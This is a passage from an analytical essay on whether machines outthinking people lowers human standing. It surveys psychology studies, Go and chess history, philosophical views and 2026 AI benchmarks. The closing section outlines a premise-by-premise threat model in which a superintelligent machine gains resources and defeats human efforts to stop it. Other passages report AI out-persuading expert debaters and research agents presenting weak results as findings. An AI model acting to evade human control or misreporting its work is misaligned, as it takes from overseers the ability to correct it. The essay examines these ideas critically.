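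Psychologists have found people doing something similar when machines overtake them. According to social identity theory, people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, and want those groups to compare well with others. If their group loses one comparison, they may start to value another, a response known as "social creativity".

In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) first found that a program's victory over a human champion at the board game Go threatened people's view of humanity as rational and refined. Then, in three experiments, participants who were prompted to compare humans with machines tended more than control groups to rate traits such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or as ones in which humans surpass machines. In a fourth study, people who felt that humans had lost their distinctiveness in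 reasoning valued the emotional traits more.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes how two Stanford social psychologists, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, tested whether news about AI changes what people think it means to be human. They listed ten traits that humans share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 traits, but the gap was small for the shared traits and large for the distinctive ones.

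About 800 other people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive traits higher. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI Effect", and they saw it again when they just told people that AI was improving. They also expected people to rate the shared traits, such as logic, as less essential, but people did not.

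So people did not quite move the goalposts. They would have said that logic never mattered much if they had wanted to protect human superiority at any cost. The effect doesn't require injured pride, either. A person who has just read about machines may take "essential to being human" to mean "essential to being human rather than a machine", and love is a better answer to that question than arithmetic. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will eventually get used to AI advances and stop redefining humanity in response.

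### Threats to human identity

In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) studied whether machines threaten people's sense of being human. They showed 182 Italians photographs of one of three kinds of robot: mechanical robots with no human resemblance, humanoids with a roughly human body that are obviously machines, or androids that closely copy human appearance. Participants rated the damage the robot might do to humans and their identity, from 1 to 7. The averages were 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids, so even the androids scored below the middle of the scale.

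In a second study, 51 psychology students, nearly all of them women, rated all three kinds of robot, including how much each kind blurs the boundary between people and machines. Androids scored 4.47 on blurring, humanoids 2.72 and mechanical robots 1.73. Differences in blurring accounted for part of the differences in perceived damage, which fits the theory that people dislike robots that undermine human distinctiveness.

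But the damage scale mixes concern about human standing with concern about danger. One of its four statements is that the robot "seems to lessen the value of human existence", and another is that it will soon control humans. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge the mixture and report that answers to the statements were highly correlated. Their results also give little support to the idea that a machine's thinking lowers human standing. Participants credited androids with more mind than the other robots, but in the first study the androids' human appearance, rather than this difference, explained why they seemed more damaging.

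Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) ran a test closer to the argument about standing in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute video, made to look like a documentary, that included an interview with a robot. The robot was either Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of its engineer, or NAO, a humanoid that clearly looks like a machine. Half the viewers heard that new robots could outperform people at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. The rest heard only that the robots could do these things. The table shows the average ratings, on scales of 1 to 7 for the two threats and 1 to 10 for support.

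| Robot | What viewers heard | Threat to human identity | Threat to jobs, resources and safety | Support for robotics research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Outperforms people | 4.56 | 4.88 | 5.12 |
| Android | Can do the tasks | 3.87 | 4.33 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid | Outperforms people | 3.65 | 4.25 | 5.85 |
| Humanoid | Can do the tasks | 3.74 | 4.49 | 5.21 |

Hearing that robots outperform people made viewers feel more threatened only if they had seen the android. Among those who had seen the humanoid, it made no significant difference to either kind of threat. Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected superior ability to matter by itself. If being outdone were enough to injure people's sense of their place in the world, viewers should have felt more threatened by the humanoid that outperforms people than by the one that merely does the tasks.

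This is only one experiment, and the combined effect of looks and ability accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. It also groups chess with weight-lifting, which hardly anyone treats as a basis for human dignity. Still, it suggests that a thinking machine that looks like a filing cabinet would humble people less than Turing supposed.

A robot's ability to disobey may trouble people more than its other abilities do. In *Can we control it?*, part of the same research programme, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans videos of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as able only to follow them. People who saw the autonomous robots found robots in general more threatening, both to human identity and to jobs, resources and safety, and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds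 of threat helped explain this opposition, but the threat to jobs, resources and safety was often the stronger explanation. At least some of the apparent concern for human uniqueness therefore seems to accompany a more practical worry about control.

### Lee Sedol and the players who stayed

The board-game players who lost to machines in public offer a different kind of evidence, because they had built their lives around being good at something people regarded as a mark of intelligence.

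Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players of his generation, lost four games out of five to the program AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, at 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He also recalled sensing a kind of defeat before the match began, because the people from DeepMind, AlphaGo's developer, looked so confident. In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he had stopped enjoying the game. Lee had other reasons to leave, including a long dispute with South Korea's professional Go association, and younger players had already overtaken him in the rankings, but he named AI as a reason himself and there is no good reason to doubt him.

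Other champions reacted differently. Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017 but went on to win more international titles. Garry Kasparov, who lost his chess match against IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, kept playing professionally until 2005 and retired at the top of the rating list.

The standard of human play rose too. For *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Decision quality improved markedly after programs surpassed people, and players made more moves that nobody had tried before. Some of the improvement must come from memorising what programs recommend, and it is slightly circular to use a program to measure how well people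 have learned from programs, but the players evidently did not give up.

The public did not lose interest in chess either. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, 25 years after Kasparov's defeat. Much of the growth was due to the pandemic and a popular television series about a chess prodigy, so it should not be credited to the machines. But it does show that a game can flourish long after people have stopped being the best at it.

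People can enjoy playing chess, and watching others play it, even if none of the players is the best in the world. They still run races for the same reason, though cars are faster. But this doesn't apply to all intellectual work, because some of it aims at discovering something first. A mathematician who wants to be the first to prove a theorem loses that chance if a machine proves it before them.

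Mathematics would keep some of its value even if machines found all the proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians argued about the proof for years. William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), thought the controversy reflected a continuing desire for human understanding of the proof and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. People could still seek that understanding from machine proofs, though they would be learning mathematics more than discovering it. I. J. Good's or Turing's generation might have found that a poor substitute for discovery, and Lee might too.

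### Whether the machine is thinking at all

Premise 3 depends on the assumption that a machine that performs like a thinker is one. The Catholic Church denies this. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, says AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". According to the note, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, emotions, relationships and personal history, whereas people call a machine intelligent because it produces suitable responses, however it produces them. On this view, the Turing test measures only the performance of particular intellectual tasks.

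These are good reasons to think that AI differs greatly from people. It is less clear whether they show that AI cannot think, since Turing had already allowed that a machine might think very differently from us. The Vatican itself is a little more cautious in one place, saying that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment.

More importantly, it claims that a person's worth depends on being created in the image of God, not on skills or achievements, and remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious person or an old person who is suffering. The tradition regards intelligence as an essential aspect of that image. But if human beings keep their dignity when they cannot use their intelligence, they also keep it when something else surpasses them. A Catholic could therefore disagree with *Antiqua et Nova* and accept that machines think without accepting that people had lost any dignity.

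Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, signed on 15 May 2026. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he warned that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. These warnings concern what people may do to one another with AI, and would apply even if it never outthought anyone. The theme of dignity still bears on whether humans lose something by being outthought. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI amid increased reliance* (2026), from the US Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB), quotes a remark from the launch that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements".

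People without religious beliefs cannot rely on the Vatican's foundation, and the suspicion that machines perform without thinking makes matters worse for some of them. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), had believed that great music could come only from a mind that had lived and suffered. In the 1990s he heard piano pieces in the style of Chopin by Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program written by the composer David Cope. He was horrified to find some of them moving. He wondered whether this meant that Chopin, music, or the human mind was shallower than he had thought.

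Hofstadter was appalled by the possibility that a bag of tricks could do what Chopin did, because people might then be bags of tricks too. He could have accepted a machine with a soul as deep as Chopin's, so his fear had little to do with whether machines outranked humans.

Cope's program worked by analysing and recombining existing works, so much of the depth that Hofstadter heard may have come from Chopin. A machine can also reach the same result as a person through a different process. A pocket calculator adds without understanding numbers, but this does not show that the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss didn't understand them. If human minds really are shallow, they were shallow before anyone built the machine, and refusing to build it would only have kept people from finding out.

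By 2023 Hofstadter was worried about rank as well. In an interview that year, he said that large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, made him feel "diminished" and "extremely inferior" because they knew so much more than he did and worked so much faster. He expected them to eclipse humanity soon, and said that it almost felt deserved. He had spent his life admiring minds and was describing what it is like to watch something overtake them, so it would be silly to dismiss his feelings as a logical mistake. But people don't deserve to be eclipsed because they know less or work more slowly, just as von Neumann's neighbours didn't deserve it for being less capable than he was.

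### Loyalty to one's own kind

Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, defended a preference for human beings whether or not they are better than anything else. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after his death in 2003, he argued that humans matter to humans and saw no need to apologize for this. He rejected the idea that humans matter from the point of view of the universe, because he thought there was no such point of view.

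Singer compares speciesism to racism. Williams thought the comparison failed because, if someone asks why we should rescue a stranger, "she is a human being" is an intelligible answer by itself. Racists, by contrast, seldom offer "he is white" as a complete reason, and usually invent a claim about intelligence or character to support it.

Williams then imagined benevolent and fair-minded aliens who learn a great deal about humanity and conclude, for good reasons, that the world would be better without us. A person who accepts Singer's impartial standpoint might have to help them. Williams thought the only question left by then would be "Which side are you on?"

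Singer replied that people have asked that same question in wars and in ethnic and religious conflicts to make doubters feel like traitors. He asked why loyalty to one's race cannot override a fair judgement if loyalty to one's species can. Williams's claim about what racists say does not fully answer this, because some racists do treat race as a sufficient reason, and admitting it does not make them less wrong. But Singer's view also faces a difficulty, because many people who reject racism would still resist the aliens and would not think they were mistaken.

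Whoever is right, Williams's view does not support the argument about standing. People can be loyal to humanity without believing that it thinks best, just as a fan can be loyal to a football team at the bottom of the league. Such loyalty could justify refusing to let cleverer beings decide humanity's future, but it gives no reason to object to their existence or to their being cleverer.

### Tasks that should stay with people

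Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, offered a more limited objection. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed to find people confiding in it, including his secretary, who knew how it worked but asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists proposed automating therapy in a similar way.

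In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers can perform them. He objected above all to putting computers in roles that call for interpersonal respect, understanding and love, such as psychiatrist and judge. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we could not tell a computer, and Weizenbaum called the question obscene. He thought that however intelligent computers became, their intelligence would always be alien to genuine human problems.

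McCarthy reviewed the book harshly and replied that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people. For some tasks this seems right. A patient with an infection wants the correct drug and need not care who or what worked out the dose. Other tasks are valuable partly because a person does them. A widow who learns that a program wrote her friend's letter of condolence may feel cheated even if every sentence was well chosen, because she wanted her friend to have thought about her. Judging is somewhere in between. A defendant wants a correct verdict, but may also want to be judged by someone who could be put on trial himself.

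The Vatican makes a similar distinction when it denies that any AI application can genuinely experience empathy and warns against replacing human relationships with simulations. Neither position supports a ban on thinking machines. Weizenbaum's would allow a machine to outthink every living chemist, as long as it did not serve as a judge.

He also feared that people who treated computers as minds would come to see themselves as computers. There is some experimental evidence for this. The paper *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people attribute a humanlike mind to machines with social and emotional abilities. They then judge real people as less human, because their view of people shifts towards their lower view of the machine, and they may treat others, including employees, worse as a result. The effect weakens when the machine has abilities that no human could have.

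That seems to conflict with Santoro and Monin's finding that news about AI makes people value distinctively human traits more. The results may differ because people respond differently to a machine they see as one of us than to one they see as something else. If so, machines that resemble people are the ones that put how people treat each other at risk, and a friendly automated voice on a helpline might be more of a problem than an alien intelligence that outthinks everyone.

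### Minds with claims of their own

Humans could also lose something more material if artificial minds mattered morally. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that such minds might acquire claims as strong as ours, or stronger, on things that humans also want. They did not argue that humans would become less valuable.

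A digital mind could copy itself in minutes, while a human child takes years to grow up. It might need far fewer resources than a human body. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would live through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. Designers might also give it much more intense pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that get an unusually large amount of well-being from each unit of resources. If we should maximise total well-being, such beings should receive nearly all resources.

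Equal rights are also hard to maintain when minds can be copied. If each mind gets one vote, whoever makes the most copies before an election wins it. If the state guarantees each mind a basic income, copying can exhaust the budget. Human societies have never had to choose between equal treatment and free reproduction in this way, because human populations grow slowly.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a compromise might require little sacrifice. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans received the remaining 0.01 per cent, someone who wants only to maximise total well-being would lose almost nothing. Humans might also do very well if digital minds produced enough wealth. In an economy a hundred thousand times larger than today's, 0.01 per cent would be ten times the whole of today's economy. But humans would still own only a tiny share, which would hurt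 anyone who cares about rank, and the agreement would have to hold long after humans had lost the means to enforce it.

The argument depends on whether machines can feel as well as think. On Singer's view, a being has interests that count if it can suffer or enjoy its life, and a machine might outthink everyone without doing either. A machine that feels nothing would have no claim to a vote or an income. Shulman and Bostrom's problem therefore gives people a reason not to create machines that feel, or at least not to create them carelessly. It gives no comparable reason to avoid machines that only outthink us, although nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which kind they have built.

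## What it means to be outthought, and where machines already do it

To outthink someone is to achieve an aim against them, or ahead of them, by reasoning, planning or predicting better. Both parties must be trying to achieve something. A detective outthinks a burglar when she works out which house he will try next and waits for him there. She doesn't outthink him if she catches him only because he trips, or because she has enough officers to put one in every house. A chess program has an aim in this sense, whether or not it wants anything, because it picks moves that lead to checkmate and changes its plan when the opponent blocks one.

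In the strictest sense, outthinking an opponent means predicting and steering them, which takes some model of what they will do. People who say that machines outthink us often mean something else. They may mean that a machine scores higher on a test, as a calculator would in an arithmetic exam, where there is no opponent. They may also mean that it works faster or in more copies. A thousand ordinary clerks can search an archive faster than one brilliant historian, though none of them has a better idea than hers. Superintelligence means exceeding the best people by far in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

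Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others. They overlap, though, since a faster thinker can win a race or a timed contest without having better ideas.

### What a chess rating leaves out

Chess is the clearest case of machines outthinking people, and players can put a number on the gap. Chess federations rate players by a method that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If a player's rating is *d* points below the opponent's, the weaker player can expect this score per game:

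expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For equal players *d* is 0, and the formula gives ½. With a rating gap of 400 it gives 1/11, or about 9 points in 100 games. With a gap of 800, 10^(800/400) is 100, so the weaker player can expect 1/101 of a point per game, or about 1 point in 100 games. That could be one win or two draws.

The best chess programs are rated close to 800 points above the best people. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any person has held, while leading programs are rated around 3600. The comparison is rough because the programs' ratings come from games against one another, and they hardly ever play people.

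A rating summarises results, so it doesn't show how the stronger player will win. Someone watching Carlsen play a top program can be nearly certain that the program will win without being able to guess its next move. Anyone who could reliably guess its moves could play as well as the program.

The number also depends on the game being closed. Both players see the whole board, start with equal pieces, take turns and agree on what counts as winning. A losing player can't add pieces, bribe the arbiter or switch to another game. People do things like that all the time in lawsuits and business disputes, where the two sides may not even want opposite things. An 800-point lead at chess is therefore very little evidence of how well a program would do outside chess, let alone of whether it could gain power over anyone.

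### Mathematics problems with known answers

Tests provide the most dramatic numbers. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model may reason at length and run code, but it must submit a definite answer that a program can check.

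The table shows how quickly scores rose. Epoch AI published the GPT-5 Pro result in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the GPT-5.4 Pro result in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last four results come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, makes the Claude models.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
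| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The problem set changed in June 2026, when Epoch AI dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Earlier models may have lost marks for right answers to faulty problems, so the old scores could be somewhat too low. But 19 faulty problems are too few to explain a rise from about 5 per cent to almost 100.

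OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it. In the original Tier 4, it could see 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions. If its models had learned those answers, they should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on them, solving 25 per cent, against 55 per cent of those Epoch AI had held back, though the difference was not statistically significant. Astra's score matches 40 correct answers out of the 41 corrected problems that remain private, so it must have solved nearly all the problems OpenAI had no access to.

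Still, someone already knew the answers to all of these problems, so open problems are a better test of whether a machine can solve something before people do. OpenAI reports that Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best bound had stood at 246 for more than a decade before the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. If "helped" means that Astra supplied the main ideas, it outthought specialists on a problem they had worked on for years. OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing Astra's role that way, but other mathematicians can check a proof whoever wrote it.

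Epoch AI has since built a benchmark from such questions. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* draws on a catalogue of 1,217 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Nobody can leak the answers to the 652 that are still unsolved.

A model that is nearly perfect at mathematics can do much worse at other work. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scores 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, it scores 57.2 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0. Even among machines, the ranking depends on the test.

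### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all of them. Two very different scores for Astra circulated in September, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, explains why.

The scores depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can retain. On the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on this harness. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent, well above its best result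 on the Standard harness.

Many reports compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol also did much better with more memory, when it could retain its reasoning and condense earlier conversation.

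The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because every model plays under the same conditions. For comparing a machine with people, the higher score seems at least as relevant, because the human players didn't have to forget everything between moves except what they had written on a notepad.

ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra took on each level with the median for people who finished it, from a test of about 500 members of the public. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected people to keep their lead in learning from little experience. But the human players were not selected for skill at puzzles, so Astra beat a typical player rather than an expert. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, and notes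 that the games are closed-ended and follow fixed rules, unlike most of life.

One of the games, a maze with guards and moving patrols, includes opponents of a sort. In a separate run that let Astra write code, it built a program to model the patrols and checked its predictions against what they did. This is predicting an opponent on a small scale, though the patrols did not predict Astra in return.

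### Contests with people

People also try to predict machines in return, and Turing's imitation game is a contest of this kind. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute games in which interrogators talked to a person and a program side by side. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a human persona, far more often than Turing's forecast required.

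Whether the machine outthought the interrogators is harder to settle. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, accepts that today's language models can pass, but denies that this makes them capable of conscious impersonation or deception. Turing let a non-expert do the judging, so a machine can win by being hard to distinguish from a person, without any strategy for fooling the particular judge. In Jones and Bergen's game, the experimenters also did part of the planning by instructing the machine to play a human.

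*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

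The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points further than the control conversation did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further still. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

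Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They learned to make more factual claims but did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the experimenters held it to roughly human message length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

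So the AI apparently won through volume and speed, not by arguing better sentence for sentence. That is less impressive than "out-persuades world champions" suggests, though matching coached champions at their own pace is still impressive. Knowing this offers little protection against AI persuasion in practice, because chatbots outside a laboratory don't have to wait 92 seconds before replying.

The AI and the debaters each tried to persuade different members of the public, rather than each other. These people had no particular reason to resist, so the experiments show that AI can steer people better than experts can, but not that it can defeat an expert who is working against it.

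Most of the AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, but neither affected a new donation decision about four and a half months later. All the persuasion was in writing and between strangers, so a friend, a doctor or a canvasser at the front door might do better.

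Machines have also beaten people at forecasting. An AI system has won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, tournaments in which people and programs give probabilities for future events. Luck may have played a large part in a single season's result. Forecasting events such as elections also differs from forecasting a rival, who can act to prove the forecast wrong.

### How long a task a machine can finish

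None of these results shows whether a machine can finish a long piece of work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tries to measure this with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a job that would take an expert two hours, however long the model itself works on it.

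The measure rose from under four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. By then METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails, and METR had too few of these to tell how far above 16 hours the model's true figure might be.

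METR responded in November with a new set of tasks, described in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially.

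Even where the time horizon can be measured, it is easy to misread, because equal proportional increases in it do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

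In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam makes the more basic objection that METR's tasks are too tidy, because researchers prefer tasks whose success a computer can check. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles far shorter pieces of real work than the charts imply, and he finds that the gap is growing. This is a serious objection to reading the chart as a forecast about jobs. However, the company data are also biased, since they cover only the work that employees chose to give to AI.

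A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for anything important. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a machine gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If a single uncorrected mistake ruins the job, the machine will finish it successfully only about 36 per cent of the time (0.98^50). Machines that notice and repair their own mistakes will succeed more often, so reliability depends heavily on whether they can tell when something has gone wrong.

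### Research that the experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this on real research. They took the central questions of two AI papers, submitted to a leading conference but not yet published, and gave each question to an AI agent, a model set up to act on its own over many steps. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

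The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken. They then rejected their own hypotheses on the basis of small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

How they failed is more informative than their marks. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of their credit. They had instructions to have other AI systems review their drafts, and across dozens of rounds those reviews never recommended acceptance. The human experts later made many of the same criticisms. The agents needed to start again, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. Human beginners do this too, but a good supervisor would have stopped it on the second day.

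Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues admit all this but argue that the papers were so bad that these limitations don't matter. When they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Both models are older and weaker than Astra, so these results don't show the limit of what machines can do now. But METR reported a similar weakness in its November update. As Newsroom America reports, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, which may explain why models' judgement lags behind their mathematics and programming.

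Machines that do poor research by themselves can still make human researchers faster. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR put the range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used mainly as an assistant. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

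### What the sceptics got right

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that these systems are unreliable, especially in situations unlike those they were trained on. The rejected papers support him on long, open-ended work. ARC-AGI-3 is harder for him to explain, since its makers designed the games to be unfamiliar and Astra learned them faster than most people. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence, partly because they lack a model of how the world works. ARC Prize did observe Astra building compact models of its games and planning with them, but LeCun's point is mostly about the physical world, and a kitchen or a building site is very different from a rule-bound puzzle.

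The philosopher Luciano Floridi went further in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), calling true AI "utterly implausible". He thought that both those who believe in it and those who reject it were mistaken, and wanted people to stop worrying about ultraintelligent machines and attend to the problems of existing technology. His example of the state of the art was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began repeating racist abuse within hours of its public release. He compared it to kitchen paper because it absorbed whatever people told it.

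That description of what machines can do is long out of date, and Tay no longer illustrates the state of AI. I. J. Good, whom Floridi quotes, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition is entirely about performance, and no machine meets it yet, as the two rejected papers show. But machines went from about 5 per cent to nearly full marks on Tier 4 in fourteen months, and it would take a specific argument to show that they can never acquire judgement in research. The evidence does not justify calling an ultraintelligent machine "utterly implausible".

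Floridi's examples of true AI, however, are film characters such as HAL in *2001* and Samantha in *Her*, who seem to understand what they are saying and perhaps to feel something. He has since described AI as a form of agency that needs no intelligence, and on that view Astra could prove theorems about prime numbers without understanding what a number is. The scores above are consistent with that view, because the programs that mark FrontierMath check whether an answer is correct, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far opinions moved. A machine with no inner life could get the same results, including beating the debaters.

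## Whether greater intelligence brings power over people

A chess program that beats Magnus Carlsen has no power over him. He can close the laptop and go to dinner. Anyone who fears machines that outthink us therefore has to explain how an advantage in thinking could spread to everything else. The usual explanation goes something like this:

1. People will build a machine that outthinks them in nearly every kind of intellectual work.
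2. That machine, or successors it helps to design, will come to outthink them by a very wide margin.
3. Whoever outthinks others by a very wide margin can gain the means to act on the world, such as inventions, money, helpers and access to computers.
4. With enough of these means, the machine could defeat any human attempt to stop it.
5. Therefore the machine could take control of human affairs.

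The conclusion is only about what the machine could do. Whether it would do it depends on its goals.

### Good's explosion and Russell's gorillas

I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

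Good was in favour of building such a machine. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of one. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

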